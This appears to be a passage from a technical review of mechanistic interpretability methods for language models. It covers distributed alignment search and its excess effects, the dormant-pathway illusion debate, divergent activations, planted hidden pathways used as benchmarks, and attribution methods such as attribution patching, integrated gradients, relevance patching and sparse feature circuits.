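The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction therefore has a larger effect than patching everything exactly when the remaining directions have a negative combined effect. The largest possible effect of one direction is $\frac{1}{2}(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert)$, which is 2.08 in the example, and the direction that achieves it bisects the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$.

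Patching one feature can legitimately change the output more than patching everything does. If the model uses both coordinates as features and they have opposite effects, then 2 is the correct effect for the first one. But when $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching everything changes the output by 1, while patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21. The second patch has a larger effect only because it moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the two inputs agree on that coordinate.

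Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compare every learned direction with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same site. Whole-state patching requires no training and transfers only what the model computed on the source input. At the last activation before the unembedding, its effect exactly equals $T$, the effect of replacing the whole input, because the logits depend only on that activation.

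They trained DAS directions at this last activation in fourteen models on up to 90 tasks. With the standard loss, the direction had a larger effect than $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. When they started from the same random directions but trained towards $T$ with a squared error, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. The standard loss keeps falling as the expected output becomes more probable, even beyond its probability on the source input, so training continues to favour directions with larger effects.

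Geometry limits how far this can go. If all pairs share one gradient direction, and it makes an angle $\theta$ with the average change in the activation, the largest effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole. The angle, measured before any training, typically predicted the maximum to within 2–6%.

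Opposing features could still explain some of the excess. In one set of grammar tasks, for example, the source sentence used a different noun as well as a different number, such as "senators" instead of "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations they tested. This rules out the change of noun as the cause, but not some other feature of plural words.

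The excess was just as common earlier in the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of the DAS effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$. Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Fixing all later attention weights at their values on the base input removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

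These results affect how we should read comparisons between methods. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on CausalGym, a benchmark for locating grammatical features. CausalGym took these scores as a sign that DAS finds the most effective features. But the comparison doesn't overturn everything in the benchmark, since one path that CausalGym had traced through a Pythia model also appeared under whole-state patching.

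### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how a direction can produce the right output even though neither of its two halves carries the signal. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three numbers and then into an output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second number could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

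Suppose we now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The base activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the source activation is $(5, 0, 5)$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. But the third number, which normally carries the signal, is still 1, and the second, dormant number is now 2, a value it never takes without patching.

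This can happen in many ways in the MLP blocks of transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task where a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops before naming the person John gave something to. The model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name position to avoid, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

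They trained one DAS direction on that block's neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8. Patching from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order should make the model answer "John". The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the model tends to favour the wrong name. "Connected part" means what remains of the direction after removing the component that does not affect the MLP's output, or that the main later heads cannot read.

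| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks, and it is close to the direction that most affects where the later heads attend (cosine similarity 0.78). Patching the residual stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

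Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights, which helps explain why that method can work at layers that don't seem to store the fact.

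### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects correct directions. They apply it to $h_3$ in the toy network. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$, and a connected part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the connected part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion even though it is the pathway the network actually uses.

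This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its length of 0.45. Subspace patching uses a direction of length 1, and when the connected part is rescaled to that length, the same patch moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, which is wrong for this network. Their broader point still holds, because the test can't identify the correct direction in the toy network with or without rescaling. After rescaling, the illusory direction has the same connected part as the correct one, so it also gives 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction.

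They also question whether there is a correct direction. The toy network's output can be written as $x - x + x$, where the first two terms are the contributions of the directions $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. They argue that the patch reveals a real pathway that another normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between correct and incorrect directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its three numbers swaps the directions' roles. For GPT-2, they reply that this view would require nearly exact cancellation in most MLP blocks between two communicating heads. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the direction's existence is little evidence of what the block has learned. Their position seems stronger to me for GPT-2, though the toy network doesn't settle the dispute.

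Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they see as a failure to find anything. They also object that a large fall in the logit difference can be trivial when the model is nearly undecided. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues answer that the model is usually confident on this task, and that three components with effects of this size would together change its answer. The facts experiment is easier to criticise because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could learn to produce one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

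### Activations the model never produces

The dormant pathway is one example of a more general problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching easily creates activations outside the model's natural range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They also found divergence from natural activations in language models when using DAS, SAE reconstructions and the simpler method of adding the average difference between two classes.

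Some divergence is harmless. If later layers ignore a direction, or respond only to whether a number is positive, an unusual value there may change nothing. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, three units read four numbers:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
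$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero. The average difference between its class A and class B activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the class B activations should turn them into class A:

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
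| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes succeed, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as evidence for the same mechanism.

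A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which becomes more likely as $u_3$ or a separate context signal increases. The first change in the table lowers the context signal needed to produce "C" from above 1.25 to above 0.75. Tests that use only context signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

A hidden pathway is harmless if the aim is only to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally computes its answer. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. The term doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive,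 and Grant and colleagues did not find a general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeeded by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

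Each planted unit computes $\text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$, where $x$ is the normalised input to a later MLP block. The researchers set $b$ just above the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention can still activate the unit. When an intervention succeeds, the researchers switch the planted units off and repeat it. If the answer flips back, they label the intervention as having succeeded by the wrong route.

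They built four kinds of pathway. The first uses new units, the second drives a single existing neuron, and the third drives 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called "in-range", drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total, including whole-state patches, average differences and several versions of DAS.

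An obvious way to catch the bad cases is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen instead look at what happens downstream:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force every neuron at the final position back into its range, layer by layer.
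3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by the typical natural logit difference.

An intervention might produce a logit difference of 3, which changes to −1 when the neurons are forced into range. If the typical natural value is 4, the score is $(3 - (-1))/4 = 1$. A variant can detect unusual combinations of activations by first projecting the later activations onto a space fitted to the most similar natural ones.

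The table shows how well each measure separates wrong-route successes from genuine ones. Each value is the probability that a random wrong-route success scores higher on that measure than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the four models and both tasks.

| Measure | First three kinds of pathway | In-range pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
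| Downstream ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Downstream ranges after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the patched site is often worse than guessing at separating wrong-route successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-route successes tend to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

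The downstream test does much better on the first three kinds, but these are the kinds it was designed to detect. New units have a natural range of zero, so forcing them into that range is almost the same as switching them off, which is how the researchers define the right label. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and the results on them depend heavily on the model and task. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, neither version was reliably better than guessing.

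The benchmark also shows how often training finds a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with one of the first three kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on that pathway. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

They then barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 main directions of variation. On the pronoun task it still succeeded 8–26% of the time, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity during ordinary DAS training cut the share of successes that depended on a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%, and the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS was restricted as before, the penalty reduced false successes, but nearly all the remaining ones used the planted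 pathway.

In the models without planted pathways, the downstream test rarely found a problem. At most 0.8% of successes from the standard interventions scored above 1. Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, produced no such scores in 2,232 successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1. These are only candidates for success by the wrong route, because nobody knows the correct mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping.

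The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of out-of-range wrong-route successes but at most 2.6% of in-range ones. The test also doesn't cover pathways through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of the excess in unmodified models. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

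### What a careful study should report

To show that a direction can control the output, it is enough to report how often it does so on new inputs. To show that the model uses the direction, a study should also report:

- how many pairs it used for training, and how the test pairs differ from them
- for a direction inside an MLP block, the effect that remains without the disconnected part
- how far the patched activations lie from natural ones, and whether the effect holds in other contexts
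- how much of the effect survives when later neurons stay within their natural ranges
- the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its uncertainty

Makelov and colleagues also recommend training directions in the residual stream where possible. Every block's output at a token position passes through it, so a signal from an earlier component can't bypass the patched activation at that position.

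Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example of the comparison with whole-state patching. Qwen2.5-0.5B receives the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and has to complete a sentence about the movie with a positive or negative word. The effects below are multiples of $T$, averaged over 100 test pairs built from the same template. The last column shows the DAS effect with all later attention weights held at their base-input values.

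| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last activation before the unembedding | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS and whole-state patching agree at "sweet". At "cherished", DAS alone would suggest that the site carries most of the sentiment, but nearly all of its effect depends on changing the attention weights. The small DAS effect at "I" is not evidence that the model uses that site. The excess at the last activation can't come from attention, because no attention block follows it.

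Whole-state patching can also miss a site that the model uses. In the tiny network with output $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, changing $a$ from 0 to 1 has no effect while $b$ is 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch each site inside the network together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and measure how much the site adds to the effect. The "whole state" column uses whichever of the two settings gave the larger effect on the training pairs. This method would still miss a site that matters only when two or more others change with it.

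## Attributing an output to individual features

Patching tests one feature per run of the model, and a single prompt can activate thousands of features. Attribution methods score all of them from a few runs. The scores are exact for the last step of the computation but are estimates for every earlier step, and some of these estimates are very inaccurate.

### Where contributions add up exactly

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, the last activation $h_L$ is a sum of separate parts. With the final rescaling included, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is

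$$LD = \frac{(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})^\top h_L}{\sigma}$$

where each $u$ holds the unembedding's weights for one token and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation. With $\sigma$ held at its value for this input, a block output $c$ contributes $(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})^\top c / \sigma$. For a feature written at strength $z$ along direction $d$, replace $c$ with $zd$. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each attention head's contribution by the position the information came from, which shows how much two parts of a prompt each add to a logit.

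Here is a two-dimensional example with $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}} = (5, -5)$ and $\sigma = 5$, the root mean square of 7 and 1:

| Part | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Attention head | (6, −2) | 8 |
| MLP block | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 6 |

The contributions add up to the logit difference, but they don't predict the effect of removing the head. Without the head, the sum is $(1, 3)$, whose scale is only 2.24, so the logit difference drops by 10.5 instead of 8.

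Later blocks are a bigger problem for direct logit attribution than the rescaling. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and that some outputs favour the answer only after a later MLP block transforms them. Direct logit attribution misses these effects, so researchers often check it by ablation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that places digits in a grid, found a head that lowers the logit of a digit already present in a column, and tested such heads by ablating them.

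Ablating a component sometimes has very little effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined 147 determinant problems on which a model wrote the wrong sign. The wrong sign's logit exceeded the right one's by 5.19 on average. The attention heads' direct contributions summed exactly to those of their layers, but ablating the best single head reduced the gap by only 0.17 and corrected no answers. Ablating a group of MLP blocks together reduced it by 2.52.

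### Estimating effects that pass through later layers

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheap estimate of what patching any activation $a$ would do to a metric $m$, such as the logit difference:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})^\top \nabla_a m$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ lists how fast $m$ changes with each number in $a$, measured on the base input. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient for every activation in the model. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which take roughly as much compute as four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute.

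The estimates add up within a layer, so an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream. He recommended using it to find candidates to test by real patching.

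False alarms in a candidate search are tolerable because real patching will catch them, but a missed component may never be tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause such misses and modified the method to reduce them. They also gave a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

### When the gradient is zero

Suppose one feature $f$ determines the output through

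$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - f)$$

The output $y$ rises with $f$ until $f = 1$ and then stays at 1, so moving $f$ from 0 to 2 changes $y$ by 1. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference in $f$, which is 2, by the gradient on the base input. If the base input has $f = 2$, the gradient is 0 and the score is 0. If it has $f = 0$, the gradient is 1 and the score is 2, twice the real effect.

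Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for scoring a network's inputs, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values. For an activation, with $N$ steps, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})^\top \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_a m \Big|_{a_{\text{base}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})}$$

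In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2 gives the correct effect of 1. Using too few steps causes an error. With five steps, at $f$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is 0.8 instead of 1.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed that zero gradients matter in practice. They scored the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 Small, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and replaced the signals on the others with values from a contrasting input. On subject–verb agreement, circuits chosen by the plain gradient completely failed to reproduce the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections. Integrated gradients with five steps avoided this, partly by giving a high score to the essential connection from the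 embedding to the first MLP block. But on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those chosen by real patching exceeded 80%.

The plain gradient is useless if the metric is the divergence between the patched and the normal output. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so its gradient on the base input is zero for every component.

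Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together and gives each a score, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this property, called completeness, among the requirements that single out the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such uniqueness proofs fix in advance the path the inputs take. The path affects the scores in a network with output $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Moving $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1 together gives each a score of 0.5, while moving $a$ first gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 1. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but neither shows that the output requires both inputs. Showing that takes a measure of joint effects.

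### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})^\top \rho$$

The backward pass used to compute $\rho$ freezes the normalisation scales and attention weights at their values on the base input. It also treats an activation function such as SiLU, defined as $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, as $x$ times a constant.

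SiLU has its minimum near $x = -1.28$, where its value is −0.28 and its gradient is 0. Moving $x$ from there to 0 changes the output by 0.28, but attribution patching gives 0 because it multiplies the change in $x$ by the gradient. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.22 and multiplying it by the change of 1.28 gives the correct 0.28. This frozen-sigmoid rule is exact when $x$ moves to 0 and only approximate for other moves.

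Where two signals multiply each other, relevance patching halves both coefficients. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, their product is 6. Activation times gradient attributes 6 to each signal, for a total of 12. Halving the coefficients reduces each attribution to 3, so the total equals the product.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 prompt pairs from the Mary and John task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also improved on attribution patching in seven other models, though the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

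Relevance patching doesn't fix every zero gradient. A ReLU multiplies $x$ by either 0 or 1, so freezing that factor gives the ordinary gradient, and the score in the earlier example at $f = 2$ is still 0. The scores also depend on which rules the researcher picks for each type of layer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* notes that layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The difference would be useful if it reflected the networks' mechanisms, but it may only reflect how someone wrote the formula.

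| Method | Multiplies the activation difference by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | (measures the effect directly) | One forward pass per component |
| Attribution patching | Gradient on the base input | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path | Usually 5–10 backward passes, more if each layer needs its own path |
| Relevance patching | Coefficient with parts of the network frozen | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

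### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied these scores to SAE features. They trained or downloaded an SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Their method then has four steps:

1. Rewrite each activation as its SAE features plus the error, and treat every strength $z_i$ and every error $\varepsilon$ as a node in the model's computation. The sum equals the original activation, so the output doesn't change.
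2. Score each feature by its change in strength times $d_i^\top \nabla_h m$, and each error by $(\varepsilon_{\text{source}} - \varepsilon_{\text{base}})^\top \nabla_h m$. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradients over ten steps because the plain gradient underestimated effects in early layers.
3. Keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold in either direction.
4. Score the connections between the nodes, and keep the strongest.

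A connection's score is the product of three numbers. Suppose the earlier feature changes by 2, each unit of that change raises the later feature by 0.5, and each unit of the later feature raises the metric by 3. The score is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 3$. The 0.5 includes only the earlier feature's direct effect on the later one, with all nodes in between held fixed.

To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

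$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged. This measures behavioural faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma were enough to recover most of the performance. With neurons as the nodes, recovering half took about 1,500 and 50,000. They left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

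The circuits they interpreted by hand recover much less. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should be followed by "have", they raised the threshold until the circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect whether "girls" is plural, others mark the boundaries of the clause, and others promote plural verbs. This is a sensible account of subject-verb agreement, but both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21.

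### Removing features a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, which is a more practical test of the feature labels. They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could fit the data equally well by learning gender or profession.

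They then computed a circuit for the classifier, read examples of text that activated each feature, and removed the features they judged irrelevant to profession (55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma). They call this procedure SHIFT. The table gives accuracy in percent on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how well the classifier's answers predict gender, ideally 50%, and "worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

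| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
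| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the repaired classifiers nearly match the ones that had balanced data. The random control is weak, since most SAE features are inactive on any given text and removing them does nothing. A better comparison removes the same number of features, chosen automatically by using the balanced labels to measure their effect on gender accuracy. In Pythia this gave 88.5% on profession and 54.3% on gender, so the human judgements worked about as well without those labels. This is good evidence that the feature labels identify what the features do to the classifier. It doesn't test the connections in the circuit, because SHIFT uses only the list of features.

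### What the error node hides

Keeping $\varepsilon$ as a node makes the scores add up, but the part of the effect in $\varepsilon$ stays unexplained. Suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the activation changes by $(1, 0.5)$ between base and source, for a total score of 1.5:

| Part | Change in the activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature along (1, 0), strength up 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 |
| Feature along (0.6, 0.8), strength up 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 |
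| Error | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |

A fifth of the effect passes through the error, and we can't tell from the circuit which property the error carries. The error's score can also understate its importance. If the error had changed by $(0.1, 0.2)$, its score would be $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, even though the error might contain two strong features with opposite effects.

In the agreement circuits, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those from attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A circuit can therefore have a clear label on every feature and still depend on vectors that nobody has interpreted. How much of the signal is in the error term varies by task. It was 74% for the cheating probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied. In the SHIFT experiment, retraining on the biased data didn't bring the gender bias back, which suggests that the errors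 there contained little gender information that a linear classifier could easily use.

### Neurons as the units

MLP neurons need no reconstruction, so a circuit made of them has no error nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with SAE features used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as neurons, but that vector has no natural coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the block. The nonlinearity acts on each of these separately, so a network can gain from aligning features with them.

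On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made circuits about 100 times smaller at equal faithfulness. Switching from integrated gradients to relevance patching closed the remaining gap with SAE features and required one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads run normally in this test.

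They also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group up or down changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

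This shows that SAE features aren't necessary for small circuits. It's less clear whether neurons are as easy to understand, because the researchers selected the 23 for their descriptions and left the other 234 out of their account. People in Marks and colleagues' study rated circuit features as far more interpretable than neurons (62 against 30 out of 100 for agreement), but those weren't the neurons inside the MLP block. The connections are also hard to interpret, because exceeding 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 of them, far too many for anyone to read.

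### Learning the scores

All the scores so far come from a fixed formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train one score $s_i$ per component. Each training step does the following:

1. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c)$, choosing $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
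3. Run the model on the base input, replacing each component's output with $\alpha_i$ times its current value plus $(1 - \alpha_i)$ times its value on the source input.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference in favour of the base input's answer.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so smaller circuits are contained in larger ones. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift. Further training lets each score adapt to which other components are active, which the fixed formulas can't do.

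The method has the highest score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test of circuit-finding methods, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is faithfulness averaged over circuits of all sizes, and a method whose circuits always matched the full model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that lower the model's preference for it. The training objective rewards this excess, much as the standard DAS loss rewards directions that have more effect than the whole activation. Training towards the model's own logit difference would better identify the components that reproduce its behaviour.

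The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's score has no upper limit and mostly reflects large circuits. They add a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the right answer comes out ahead. On this measure, their method beats integrated gradients for some types of component and falls slightly behind for others. Sampling small budgets more often during training puts their method ahead but lowers its benchmark score.

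## Measuring how features interact

An attribution score gives each feature one number, which can't show that an output depends on two features together. To measure that dependence, researchers compare the model's outputs with both features present, with each one alone, and with neither. This comparison also explains why removing a component from one run and restoring it to another can give very different results.

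### AND, OR and XOR

Write $y(1,0)$ for the output when the first of two features is present and the second is absent, and likewise for the other cases. The interaction is

$$I = y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0)$$

The interaction $I$ is the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the two features' effects are additive, $I$ is zero.

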